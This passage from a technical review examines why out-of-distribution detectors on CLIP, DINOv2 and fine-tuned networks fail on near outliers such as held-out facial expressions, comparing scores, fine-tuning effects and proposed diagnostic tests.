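Yang, Yu and Desell attribute the difference to how captions use the class names. CC3M contains many pictures captioned with the make and model of a car, and they look much like the pictures in Stanford Cars. The same goes for dishes such as doughnuts and pizza. But many pictures captioned "angry" show no human face, and one shows an angry fist.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on inspected examples, and nobody measured how much the captions reveal about expressions. Pictures of fists captioned "angry" are also the wrong evidence, because the training task still rewards a network for telling angry faces from others if the word appears more often with angry faces than with other faces. A better argument would be that captions of portraits usually name the person or the event and leave out the expression, which someone could check by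 counting how often such captions mention it.

The inspected captions also can't explain the image features, because they come from CC3M, which was used only to train CLIPN's encoder for negated phrases. CLIPN's frozen image encoder was trained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned images. The explanation therefore fits the harm done by the learned "no" better than the weak softmax result.

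Another possible explanation is that the text vectors describe expressions poorly, even though the image features represent them, because a phrase written for objects, such as "a photo of a ...", fits "fear" or "disgust" awkwardly. Reiss and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet features for another set of faces, but Yang, Yu and Desell did not train one on CLIPN's features for Faces, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

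The 44.2% result is odd because strict label blindness predicts 50%. An AUROC reliably below 50% would mean that the features carry information related to the held-out expressions but the score uses it in the wrong direction. If the reported spread is a standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 48%, which excludes 50%. But three splits of seven expressions are too few to trust this interval, since the splits may share a held-out expression and the result may depend on which expressions were drawn. There are only 28 ways to hold out one or two of the seven, and CLIPN needs no retraining, so anyone with the weights could test them all.

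### Level and sharpness

A detector can also fail to use information in the similarities themselves. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) ran seven detectors with CLIP on seventeen sets of known data. Every detector accepted more than 80% of the outliers on at least one set, and the ranking of the detectors changed from set to set.

They explain the changes with two properties of the similarities $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$. Level is the largest similarity, $\max_c\ell_c$, which measures how well the image fits its best name in absolute terms. Sharpness is how far the largest similarity exceeds the average, $\max_c\ell_c-\mathrm{mean}_c\,\ell_c$.

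Softmax discards the level. If every similarity rises by the same amount $\gamma$, the numerator and the denominator are both multiplied by $e^{\gamma/\tau}$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{(\ell_i+\gamma)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\ell_j+\gamma)/\tau}}=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

An image with similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 thus gets the same MCM score as one with 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, although it fits all three names better. When the temperature is large compared with the range of the similarities, as in MCM, the largest softmax value is approximately

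$$\frac1K+\frac{1}{K\tau}\left(\max_c\ell_c-\mathrm{mean}_c\,\ell_c\right)$$

so MCM measures sharpness and almost nothing else. The maximum logit score, which here is simply the largest similarity, measures level.

The table gives the FPR95 for some of the seventeen datasets. NegLabel, in the last column, adds words from outside the class list.

| Known data | MCM | Maximum logit | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
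| ImageNet | 61 | 75 | 47 |
| CUB-200 birds | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT satellite images | 98 | 61 | 38 |
| Paintings | 90 | 99 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83 | 65 | 89 |
| MNIST digits | 32 | 24 | 70 |

With ImageNet as the known data, MCM beats maximum logit. With birds as the known data, maximum logit does better, accepting 2% of the outliers while MCM accepts 23%. A bird photograph fits all 200 species names fairly well, so its logits are high but no name stands out by much, whereas most outliers fit none of the names.

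Ming and colleagues proved that softmax can only reduce the share of accepted outliers, given an assumption about the outliers' similarities and a high enough temperature. They checked this on ImageNet. The bird result means these conditions don't hold everywhere.

Maximum logit succeeded on CUB-200 with outliers from a shared pool of general photographs, and a detector could reject most of these because they don't show birds. The result therefore doesn't show that maximum logit can detect unfamiliar birds. A held-out species would match the other bird names about as well as the known species do, so maximum logit would probably detect it far less often.

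To test whether detectors waste this information, De la Jara and colleagues built a guard that accepts an image only if its original score, level and sharpness are all typical of the known data. The level and sharpness terms also include similarities for parts of the image. Across five tasks, the guard lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. Replacing level and sharpness with random noise raised FPR95 to 54.1%, so the gain doesn't come merely from having more ways to reject an image. The similarities evidently contain information that MCM discards.

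The guard was less dependable on two newer models of the same type, SigLIP 2 and PE-Core. It improved the average for both but made five of the ten results worse. In a separate comparison of the three models, the best detector based on class names changed with the model in 7 of 13 groups of data. Choosing a score from a published ranking for CLIP on ImageNet is therefore a considerable risk.

### Negative words from WordNet

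NegLabel supplements the class names with roughly 10,000 "negative" words from WordNet, a dictionary of English arranged by meaning. An image is treated as an outlier if it matches the negative words better than the class names. This improved detection on ImageNet but worsened it on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

De la Jara and colleagues found that 89.5% to 93.0% of the words NegLabel chose for other datasets were also among those it chose for ImageNet, although the method is supposed to choose words to suit the known classes. They conclude that success depends on whether WordNet happens to cover the difference between the known data and the outliers. ImageNet is an unusually favourable test because its own categories come from WordNet.

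The negative words would need to include the held-out class or something close to it. A general dictionary is unlikely to list a car by make, model and year. It does list emotions, but the word "anger" is useful only if CLIP can match it to an angry face.

### Current results on close outliers

The usual far outliers for ImageNet have become a poor test of these detectors. De la Jara and colleagues found the same photograph in ImageNet's validation set and in the Places scenes, where it counts as an outlier. They also measured how close each outlier's CLIP features were to those of a sample of ImageNet images. The threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet also accepted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images in the four standard outlier sets. They caution that this doesn't estimate how many duplicates exist.

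*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test, ImageNet-X, which splits ImageNet into 500 known classes and 500 outlier classes. The split separates closely related classes, such as the dalmatian (known) and the Great Pyrenees (outlier). These are adjacent outliers, but they were chosen for their similarity rather than at random. The table compares AUROCs on ImageNet-X with those on older benchmarks and on FMoW, a set of satellite images with 31 known and 31 held-out types of building or land use.

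| Detector | Far outliers | SSB-hard and NINCO | ImageNet-X | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5 | 63.7 | 74.3 | 52.8 |
| NegLabel | 94.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 53.7 |
| EOE | 93.1 | 67.9 | 77.1 | 55.5 |
| CLIPN, agree-to-differ | 93.8 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 55.9 |
| NegPrompt, 16 images per known class | 92.7 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 56.3 |

EOE uses a language model to suggest names for possible outliers, and NegPrompt learns negative phrases from a few labelled images. NegLabel does better than MCM on the two older benchmarks, SSB-hard and NINCO, but worse on ImageNet-X. CLIPN's lead over MCM shrinks from 19 points on the older benchmarks to 3 on ImageNet-X. Part of the larger lead may have come from differences between photo collections, which ImageNet-X largely removes by splitting a single dataset.

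Classifiers trained on all of ImageNet still detect near outliers better than CLIP-based methods do. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs of 79% to 82% for such classifiers, compared with 59.9% for MCM, 75.5% for NegLabel and 77.6% for the paper's new method, SynOOD. SynOOD repaints known images until the main object disappears but the setting stays, then uses the repainted images to adjust CLIP's features and the negative words.

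The results on FMoW most closely resemble the failure on Faces, with every detector scoring between 51% and 57%. CLIP correctly classified 20% to 23% of the images among the 31 known types, compared with about 3% for guessing. Learning from a few labelled images raised that to as much as 40%, but no detector's AUROC rose above 56.4%. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, the same kind of training raised accuracy on familiar camera locations from 8% to as much as 45%, but detection got worse. The best detector there was NegLabel, which scored 78.7% without using any training images. Evidently, improving recognition of the known classes doesn't guarantee better rejection of the others.

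Newer CLIP-type models have not clearly improved at matching unusual pictures to words. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on pictures of up to 560 concepts, including fictional things and fine-grained textures. It counts a concept as recognised if the picture matches its name better than about 95% of unrelated pictures match any name on the list. On the harder pictures, the best model recognised 59.6%, and the average rose only from 51.4% for models released in 2024 to 52.4% for those from 2025. These pictures were chosen because an older CLIP model gave them low similarity to the right name, which partly explains the low scores. The benchmark doesn't test outlier detection, but a detector that relies on names can't do well if the model can't match the pictures to the names.

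### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and generates text. A builder could give it the list of known classes and ask whether a picture shows any of them, instead of relying on the picture's similarity to fixed phrases. The prompt could also define the task, for instance by telling the model to consider expressions and ignore identities.

*Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses such a model less directly, to help generate names for possible outlier classes. With Food-101 as the known data and LLaVA-1.5 as the model, it reports an average AUROC of 99.75%, compared with 99.72% for EOE using the same model. The outliers were again plants, scenes and textures, on which plain MCM had already reached 99.4% in 2022, so this test leaves almost no room for improvement. There is far more room on held-out dishes, where CLIPN reached 84.9%. LLaVA-1.5 is also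 several generations behind the best current models, so its results are a poor guide to how those would handle an unfamiliar dish or expression.

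## What fine-tuning on the in-distribution labels adds and removes

A frozen backbone is usually good at rejecting unfamiliar kinds of images but poor at rejecting unfamiliar classes within a familiar kind. Fine-tuning on the in-distribution labels teaches the network how the known classes differ, which helps it reject held-out classes that differ in similar ways. But if every training image is a microscope slide, recognising slides does not lower the training loss, and the network may stop distinguishing a slide from a street sign.

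### What the labels add

In *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Sun and Li analyse the gain from labels with a graph whose points are altered copies of the known images. Without labels, the strength of the link between two copies is the probability that a single image produces both. Labels add links between copies of different images from the same class. They take the features from the main eigenvectors of the matrix of links, then place each outlier according to its links with the known images.

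The theorem concerns the error of a linear classifier that separates known inputs from outliers. It gives a lower limit on how much labels reduce this error, which grows with

$$\left[1+\lVert A_{OI}\rVert_F^2\left(2N^2-\lVert A\rVert_F^2\right)\right]\lVert q\rVert_F^2$$

Here $A_{OI}$ holds the links between outliers and known points, $A$ the links among the $N$ known points, and $q$ the links between known points and the labelled classes. Labels should therefore help most when the outliers have strong links to the known data. For a network trained on two breeds of cat, labels should help more with detecting a third breed than with detecting dogs. The theorem compares upper bounds on the two errors, so it doesn't guarantee that labels reduce the error itself.

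Du, Sun and Li tested this with a ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-100, with and without its labels. The table gives AUROCs for nearest-neighbour distance and for a linear classifier trained on three quarters of the outliers.

| Outliers | Nearest neighbour, no labels | Nearest neighbour, labels | Linear classifier, no labels | Linear classifier, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.6 | 74.3 | 85.9 | 89.0 |
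| Textures | 61.7 | 81.1 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Resized scenes | 57.9 | 85.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| House numbers | 93.9 | 86.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The linear classifier behaves as the theorem predicts. Labels improve it by 3 points on CIFAR-10, the near outliers, and hardly at all on the other outliers, where it was already almost perfect.

Nearest-neighbour distance gains far more, on far outliers as well as near ones. It gains 28 points on the resized scenes, although the features were just as separable without labels. The average gain over the study's five sets of far outliers is about 12 points, compared with 16 on CIFAR-10. Much of the benefit of labels therefore comes from better arranging information that the features already contained. Training on labels makes the coordinates that separate the classes larger relative to the rest.

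On the house-number data, fine-tuning on the labels lowered nearest-neighbour detection by 7.5 points, even though a linear classifier could still perfectly separate the in-distribution data from the outliers.

### The domain feature collapse argument

Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that training on a single visual domain has a more drastic cost. They divide an image into class features $x_y$, which determine its class, and domain features $x_d$, which determine its domain. The two parts are independent, and every training image comes from the same domain. Their theorem states that any representation that is sufficient for the class and has the lowest bottleneck loss satisfies

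$$I(x_d;z)=0$$

They call this domain feature collapse. The proof follows the one for label blindness, with the class label in place of the surrogate task. In their example, a classifier labels Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur and ignores the colour.

The theorem constrains $z$ on the training distribution, but not on unfamiliar inputs in deployment. Suppose every dinosaur in the training set is green, and one coordinate of $z$ is $w$ times the amount of purple in the image. This coordinate is zero for all the training images, whatever the value of $w$. It therefore carries no information, and the bottleneck loss is the same for every $w$. The theorem allows any value of $w$, but a purple dinosaur would stand out if $w$ were large and look normal if $w$ were zero. If the domain features vary a little in training, as the shade of a stain varies between slides, the theorem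 implies that $z$ doesn't depend on this variation, but it still doesn't determine how the network responds to a colour that no slide contains.

*Beyond the Class Subspace*, a 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, gives a better reason to expect $w$ to shrink. It analyses a linear network whose training loss includes a penalty on large weights. A weight that responds only to purple adds to the penalty and never reduces the classification error, so it is zero at the optimum. An outlier that differs from the known data only in directions that don't help classification then gets the same features as a known input. This argument depends on the penalty, or a similar preference for small weights, rather than on information theory.

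Yang, Kar and colleagues describe supervised features as rich in class information. But full compression would also make held-out classes harder to detect, because their theorem guarantees only that the features keep the information the known labels require.

### Results on single-domain datasets

Yang, Kar and colleagues assembled 11 datasets, including colon tissue under a microscope (Colon), kidney tissue (Tissue), satellite images (EuroSAT), clothing, butterflies, playing cards, leaf diseases and yoga poses. They held out a random third of the classes in each dataset as in-domain outliers and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The out-of-domain outliers were digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, chest X-rays and three collections of small photographs.

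This study fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 and a small DINOv2 transformer on the known classes, and compared them with the same DINOv2 network frozen. Both this study and the follow-up use OpenOOD's version of FPR95, the share of known images that a detector rejects while catching 95% of the outliers. The averages exclude the Rock dataset.

| Detector | FPR95, in-domain | FPR95, out-of-domain | AUROC, in-domain | AUROC, out-of-domain |
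|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 79.7 | 0.9 | 65.1 | 99.6 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 61.9 | 25.4 | 75.8 | 91.0 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, softmax | 65.4 | 43.0 | 75.1 | 82.0 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, nearest neighbour | 64.4 | 25.8 | 76.1 | 91.1 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 59.9 | 16.2 | 78.4 | 94.4 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, softmax | 61.8 | 38.9 | 78.3 | 87.4 |

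The first two rows differ only in training, and there fine-tuning reduces false alarms by 18 points for held-out classes but adds 24 points for out-of-domain outliers. Comparing the frozen DINOv2 network with the ResNet-50 and softmax makes this trade-off look very large, but that comparison also changes the backbone and the score.

Fine-tuning helps detect held-out classes much more on some datasets than on others. With nearest-neighbour distance, fine-tuning DINOv2 raised the AUROC by about 19 points on Colon, EuroSAT and the butterflies, but by less than 2 points on food, clothing, waste and Tissue, and it slightly lowered the AUROC on Rock. From the labels for the known classes, the model evidently learns some distinctions that carry over to new classes, but how many depends on the dataset.

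Out-of-domain detection can be surprisingly poor after fine-tuning. With softmax on the fine-tuned ResNet-50, the FPR95 on EuroSAT was higher for non-satellite images (49.8%) than for unseen kinds of land use (41.3%). This is hard to explain without something like the mechanism that Yang, Kar and colleagues propose.

However, their abstract overstates one result. It gives an FPR95 of 53% for a medical classifier tested on MNIST digits, but the detailed results for Colon show 38.2% for MNIST and 53.0% as the average over all eight out-of-domain sets. Results for the individual sets range from 3.3% for chest X-rays to 96.1% for textures. They also cite chest X-rays as evidence that nearby domains cause trouble, using a figure of 41.0% from ReAct, a score that clips unusually large activations. ReAct was the worst of the six scores they tried on those X-rays.

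Strict collapse can't explain the results, because detection depends too much on the choice of score. On Tissue, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 detected out-of-domain outliers with an AUROC of 71.3% using softmax and 99.2% using Mahalanobis distance. By Fano's inequality, the 99.2% result means that the features carry at least 0.66 of the 1 bit needed on a balanced test. Averaged over the datasets, switching from softmax to Mahalanobis distance removes more than half of the false alarms without changing the network.

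Fine-tuning probably removed or weakened some domain information, since neither fine-tuned network came close to the frozen network's 0.9% with any of the single-stage scores. But much of softmax's failure comes from not using the information that remains.

### Filtering by domain first

If frozen features are good at one task and fine-tuned features at the other, a detector can use both. Yang, Kar and colleagues do this in two stages:

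1. Compute the distance from the input to its 50th nearest training image, using frozen DINOv2 features. Reject the input if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the distances for training images.
2. Score the remaining inputs with an ordinary detector on the fine-tuned network.

On the fine-tuned ResNet-50, the filter cut the out-of-domain FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance from 25.8% to 2.5% and left the in-domain FPR95 almost unchanged (64.4% and 64.3%). On the fine-tuned DINOv2, the out-of-domain FPR95 fell from 25.4% to 3.2%, but the in-domain FPR95 rose by about 3 points. The filter improved out-of-domain detection with nearest-neighbour distance for every dataset and network, on all five seeds.

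The filter can't detect held-out classes, because they pass the first stage by design. It also wrongly rejects about 1% of known images because its threshold is set at the 99th percentile.

The filter's success shows that frozen DINOv2 features distinguish the domains well. Yang, Kar and colleagues also treat it as strong evidence for domain feature collapse, but a good domain detector would help just as much if the fine-tuned features had kept the domain information and the second-stage score had not used it.

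The filter largely fails on Rock, a dataset of just over 2,000 pictures of seven kinds of rock, ranging from close-ups to landscapes. One picture in the marble class shows a kitchen with a marble countertop. Such images lie far from the others, so the 99th-percentile distance is large, about 1.78 compared with 0.47 for Colon. Most outliers fall within that distance, and the two-stage detector's out-of-domain FPR95 is 52.5%, only a little better than the 61.8% without the filter.

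The features don't cause this, since nearest-neighbour distance on the same frozen features, without the fixed threshold and the second stage, has an FPR95 of 6.6% on Rock. Moving the threshold to the 98th percentile cuts the two-stage detector's FPR95 to 27.9%, while moving it to the 99.9th raises it to 60.1%. Yang, Kar and colleagues reasonably suggest asking whether Rock is really a single-domain dataset, but someone building a detector can't always know that a few odd pictures have got into the training set. Including Rock would raise the two-stage detector's average out-of-domain FPR95 from 2.5% to about 7%.

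### Variance confined to class directions

*Beyond the Class Subspace* restates the problem in terms of geometry. The covariance of the features splits into two parts, the spread between class means and the spread within classes:

$$\Sigma=\Sigma_{between}+\Sigma_{within}$$

With $C$ known classes, the class means vary along at most $C-1$ independent directions. If training shrinks the spread within classes, nearly all the variance ends up in those few directions, and differences between domains appear only as small variations in the remaining ones. The researchers call this domain-sensitivity collapse.

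They measure it with the effective rank. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th main direction, the effective rank is

$$r_{eff}=\exp\left(-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\ln\hat\lambda_i\right)$$

Two directions with half the variance each give an effective rank of 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4.

The paper proves that distances can't separate outliers from known inputs if the two groups overlap in the class directions and both vary very little in the others. Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in directions with little variation, but in practice people limit this effect by adding a constant to the covariance for stability. A similar result holds for softmax, because the classification layer responds mainly to the class directions.

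This claim is weaker than $I(x_d;z)=0$, and more plausible. A small movement can still carry information, and the researchers say another scoring rule might recover it. Their measurements suggest that some information remains. On the six datasets with the lowest effective rank relative to the number of classes, outliers had more energy outside the class directions than known inputs did in 28 of 30 splits.

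The table shows results for the fine-tuned ResNet-50, whose features have 2,048 coordinates, on the eight datasets in the follow-up. The last two columns give the out-of-domain FPR95.

| Dataset | Known classes | Effective rank | Variance within classes | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 53.0 | 12.7 |
| Fashion (clothing) | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 19.7 | 6.3 |
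| Tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 76.7 | 3.7 |
| EuroSAT | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 49.8 | 13.7 |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 63.7 | 52.2 |
| Yoga | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| Garbage (waste) | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 34.7 | 14.5 |
| Rock | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 71.3 | 46.5 |

On five datasets, the features closely match the description, with an effective rank near the number of classes and less than 8% of the variance within classes. The Yoga features also have a low effective rank, but most of their variance lies within classes, so a low rank alone doesn't show that the variance follows the class directions.

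Across datasets, effective rank doesn't predict detection performance well. Rock has by far the highest rank and some of the worst results, while Fashion has one of the lowest ranks and the best softmax result. Other differences between the datasets could hide a real effect, since Rock has only 1,245 training images and the network classifies only 67% of its test images correctly. But the comparison doesn't support the claim that a collapse in rank explains most of the failures.

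### Teacher-Guided Training

A stronger test is to change the geometry and see whether detection improves. *Beyond the Class Subspace* does this with Teacher-Guided Training, which uses a frozen DINOv2 network as the teacher for the network being fine-tuned.

Let $u(x)$ be the teacher's features, $\mu$ their mean over the training set, and $P_{cls}$ the projection onto the directions between the teacher's class means. The training target is what remains after removing those directions:

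$$u_{dom}(x)=(I-P_{cls})\,(u(x)-\mu)$$

An extra output head predicts this remainder from the student's features. The training loss is the ordinary classification loss plus one minus the cosine similarity between the prediction and the target. After training, the builder discards the teacher and the extra head, so running the detector takes no more compute than before. The two-stage filter, by contrast, has to run DINOv2 on every input.

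The table averages the paper's results for the ResNet-50 over the eight datasets.

| Score | FPR95, out-of-domain, ordinary | FPR95, out-of-domain, guided | FPR95, in-domain, ordinary | FPR95, in-domain, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 50.5 | 42.2 | 71.2 | 66.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 35.0 | 22.7 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 22.5 | 15.6 | 68.4 | 63.2 |

The paper's summary reports gains for Mahalanobis distance of 11.6 points out-of-domain and 11.1 in-domain, but its results for the individual datasets average to gains of 6.9 and 5.2. For nearest-neighbour, the averages in the summary match those calculated from the individual datasets.

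Guidance helps at least a little with held-out classes as well as with other domains. On Colon, the in-domain AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 89.3% to 94.8%. This makes sense because the target excludes only the directions that separate the known classes. If a held-out tissue type differs from the known types in another direction, learning the target helps the student keep that difference.

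It is less clear whether the higher rank causes the improvement. The average effective rank rose from 60 to 84, but on Fashion, where it rose from 6.2 to 18.0, softmax's out-of-domain FPR95 worsened from 19.7% to 53.7%. On Garbage, the rank fell, but nearest-neighbour detection of out-of-domain outliers improved slightly. Guidance also improved the network's classification of rocks and food by about 8 and 5 points, which might help detection by itself.

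When the student was also a DINOv2 network, detection by nearest-neighbour distance improved by only 1 to 2 points. The researchers suggest that a student has little to learn from a teacher with the same starting weights.

### Two scores on the same frozen features

The follow-up also tests the frozen teacher alone with Mahalanobis distance, which gives an in-domain FPR95 of 100% on Colon, the worst possible result. The earlier paper reported 67.4% on the same dataset, using nearest-neighbour distance on frozen DINOv2 features.

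The protocols appear to match. Both papers use the small DINOv2 transformer, hold out three of Colon's nine tissue types, average over five splits and compute FPR95 in the same way. Their softmax results for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 also agree to within rounding on Colon and four other datasets, which suggests that the splits are the same. The score is the main known difference. For those five datasets, the frozen features gave these in-domain results:

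| Dataset | FPR95, nearest neighbour | FPR95, Mahalanobis | AUROC, nearest neighbour | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 67.4 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 28.6 |
| EuroSAT | 69.1 | 65.1 | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| Fashion | 65.6 | 63.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 |
| Food | 80.0 | 89.3 | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Tissue | 89.3 | 88.8 | 58.7 | 59.9 |

With OpenOOD's definition, the 100% means that a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the held-out images would also reject every known image.

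Mahalanobis distance on the teacher's full features has an AUROC of 28.6%, so those features do contain information about which tissue types are new. If they contained none, the AUROC would be 50%. The held-out image has a smaller distance than the known one, and so is rated more normal, in about 71% of pairs. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 71.4%, close to the 73.0% for nearest-neighbour distance. *Beyond the Class Subspace* explains the result by saying that the teacher's class-suppressed residuals "retain no information about tumour grading or tissue subtype", but the test used the full features, not the residuals.

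One possible cause is that the held-out tissue types vary little and lie close to the centre of a known class, while many known images lie further out. An FPR95 of exactly 100% on all five splits is unusual enough that a numerical fault is also worth ruling out, though the same detector's FPR95 on out-of-domain outliers was 0.35%.

Fine-tuning on the labels of the known tissue types improved both the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors and made the choice between them matter much less. In the earlier paper, the fine-tuned DINOv2 network detected held-out types with an AUROC of 91.8% using nearest-neighbour distance and 90.0% using Mahalanobis distance.

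## Tests of whether two detectors fail for the same reason

Yang, Yu and Desell write that detectors such as CLIPN "fail in a similar manner" to detectors built without labels. Their evidence is that both kinds have AUROCs near 50% and FPR95s near 95% on unseen facial expressions. These figures show that the detectors fail about equally badly, but they don't show why.

### Why similar AUROCs can have different causes

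An AUROC summarises how a detector orders pairs of images, and many different orderings give the same AUROC. If two detectors each reject 60 of 100 outliers, the number that both reject can be anywhere from 20 to 60.

Barkley and colleagues applied global Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED to the same frozen DINOv3-L features, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. The AUROCs were 97.0% and 96.9%, respectively. But a close match on one dataset can be misleading. In their experiments with BERT, an older language model, the same two detectors had similar AUROCs on a set of user requests (79.1% and 81.5%) but very different ones on a set of film reviews with other kinds of text as outliers (96.5% and 80.2%).

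An AUROC near 50% is even less informative because it can result from missing information, a poor score, rankings that cancel out, or ambiguous images.

Yang, Yu and Desell offer some evidence about the cause in heatmaps of their SimCLR network, which suggest that the eyebrows and mouth have little effect on its features. But these heatmaps can't show whether the same is true of CLIPN's image features. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann also point out in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) that some methods of visualising networks have proved misleading.

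For practical purposes, two detectors fail for the same reason if the same change would fix both. That change could be a different backbone, a better score or some in-distribution labels, and six kinds of test could distinguish these cases.

### Matched backbones

The SimCLR and CLIPN detectors that did badly on Faces differ in their training images, training task and score. A matched comparison would train one architecture on the same images for the same length of time, once each with fine class labels, coarse class labels, captions and no labels. The experimenter would then freeze all four networks and apply the same score to the same held-out classes.

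If full compression causes the failures, detection should depend on whether the pretraining labels distinguish the held-out classes from the known ones. A detector should perform near chance on unseen dog breeds if its network was trained on the label "dog", but not if the network was trained on breed names. If the score causes the failures, all four detectors may do badly, but a better score should improve all four.

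The captions also need to be controlled, which could be done by comparing a set that names only the person in each portrait with a set that also gives the expression. If only the second set produces a useful detector, that would support Yang, Yu and Desell's explanation of CLIPN's failure much better than examples of angry fists do.

Every backbone should face the same class splits, because some splits are much harder than others. Yang, Kar and colleagues report noticeable variation for this reason. Suppose two backbones have these AUROCs:

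| Split | Backbone A | Backbone B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| 2 | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| 3 | 70 | 72 | 2 |
| 4 | 80 | 83 | 3 |
| 5 | 90 | 93 | 3 |

If the results came from separate random splits, the average difference of 3 points would have a standard error of about 10 points. When both backbones are tested on the same splits, the standard error is about 0.3. The comparison still requires many splits, preferably from several datasets, because splits of one dataset share classes and so aren't independent.

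Miyai and colleagues came closest to this design. Besides the ResNet-50s, they compared three small vision transformers pretrained on the same ImageNet images, using CIFAR-100 as the known data. The table gives a linear head's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the AUROCs of its softmax score.

| Transformer pretrained with | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-10 outliers | AUROC, ImageNet-30 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
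| Class labels | 75.7 | 75.7 | 89.5 |
| iBOT, no labels | 78.5 | 74.4 | 55.5 |
| DINO, no labels | 76.5 | 73.3 | 56.6 |

On ImageNet-30, the two self-supervised transformers look almost label-blind. But nearest-neighbour distance on the same features had an AUROC of at least 99.9% for all three, so missing information can't explain the softmax results. As with the ResNets, differences in sharpness between the datasets may explain some of that near-perfect result. The comparison also doesn't include coarse labels, captions or held-out classes from the same dataset, and the training recipes differ.

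Yang, Kar and colleagues made another partial comparison. They trained one ResNet-50 from scratch on the known classes with supervised contrastive learning, and fine-tuned another that had been pretrained on ImageNet's labels. With nearest-neighbour distance, the first network averaged an AUROC of 78.0% on held-out classes and the second averaged 76.1%. ImageNet pretraining may therefore add little once a network has learned the known classes, but the two networks also differ in their loss functions and training lengths. The full matched comparison has been proposed but not yet run.

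### Probes trained on the outliers

An oracle probe is a classifier trained on frozen features from both known and held-out classes. It tests whether the features separate the two groups. A deployed detector couldn't use one, because nobody has labelled examples of the outliers in advance.

The probe must be tested on images that weren't used to train it. With 2,048 features, a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any 1,000 training images, even with random labels. For facial expressions, the test images should also show people who aren't in the training images, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising faces.

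If the probe and the ordinary score both do badly, the result fits label blindness. If the probe does well and the score does badly, the features contain the information needed to detect the outliers, but the score doesn't use it. If the score does better than the probe, the probe is too weak, since both use the same features.

Li and colleagues and Long and colleagues ran this test with linear probes on ImageNet classifiers, and Reiss and colleagues did so on held-out facial expressions. Balachandran found an especially large gap on text. After a language model had learned the other newsgroups, the better of two distance scores had an AUROC of 57% on the group about Mac hardware, while a linear probe on the same features reached 91%. By Fano's inequality, the probe's result means that the features carry at least 0.25 bits on a balanced test, whereas the score alone would imply a minimum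 of only about 0.004.

A high probe result with a low score can also come from a faulty split. Balachandran put outlier classes into the detector's stored training examples in 20 settings and left 32 settings clean. A rule that flagged any setting with a probe AUROC of at least 95% and a best score below 65% caught 18 of the 20 faulty settings and flagged one of the 32 clean ones. That clean setting used a ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, which is a hard pair. Removing the suspect class from the stored examples and refitting the detector is a more reliable check. It raised the best score from 25–78% to 81–100%.

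Even in a clean split, the gap doesn't prove that someone chose a bad score. Suppose outliers have the same covariance $\Sigma$ as known inputs but a mean shifted by $\Delta$. Balachandran shows that the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector fitted only to known inputs depends on the shift through its length alone,

$$\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\rVert$$

and not through its direction. The probe learns the direction from the outliers, so it can ignore variation that the detector has to include. To blame the score, an experimenter should show that a different score does better without using outliers.

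The direction may also be specific to the outliers used to train the probe. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards, porcupines and an extra "outlier" class of cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but did badly on hamsters and mice. Similarly, a probe trained on angry faces might not detect fearful ones. Training it on one held-out expression and testing it on another would show whether the features contain a more general sign of an unfamiliar expression.

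### Why a weak probe doesn't prove absence

A probe can fail because it can't use information that the features contain. In the earlier example with known classes centred on −5 and +5 and outliers around 0, a linear probe has an AUROC of about 50% because it ranks the outliers between the two classes. The feature separates the outliers from the known classes almost perfectly, and a small nonlinear network would find them easily.

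It therefore helps to distinguish all the information in the features from the part that a given family of classifiers can use. If $\mathcal V$ is the family and $g(y\mid z)$ is the probability that one of its classifiers gives to the correct label, the usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(z\to y)=H(y)-\min_{g\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 g(y\mid z)\right]$$

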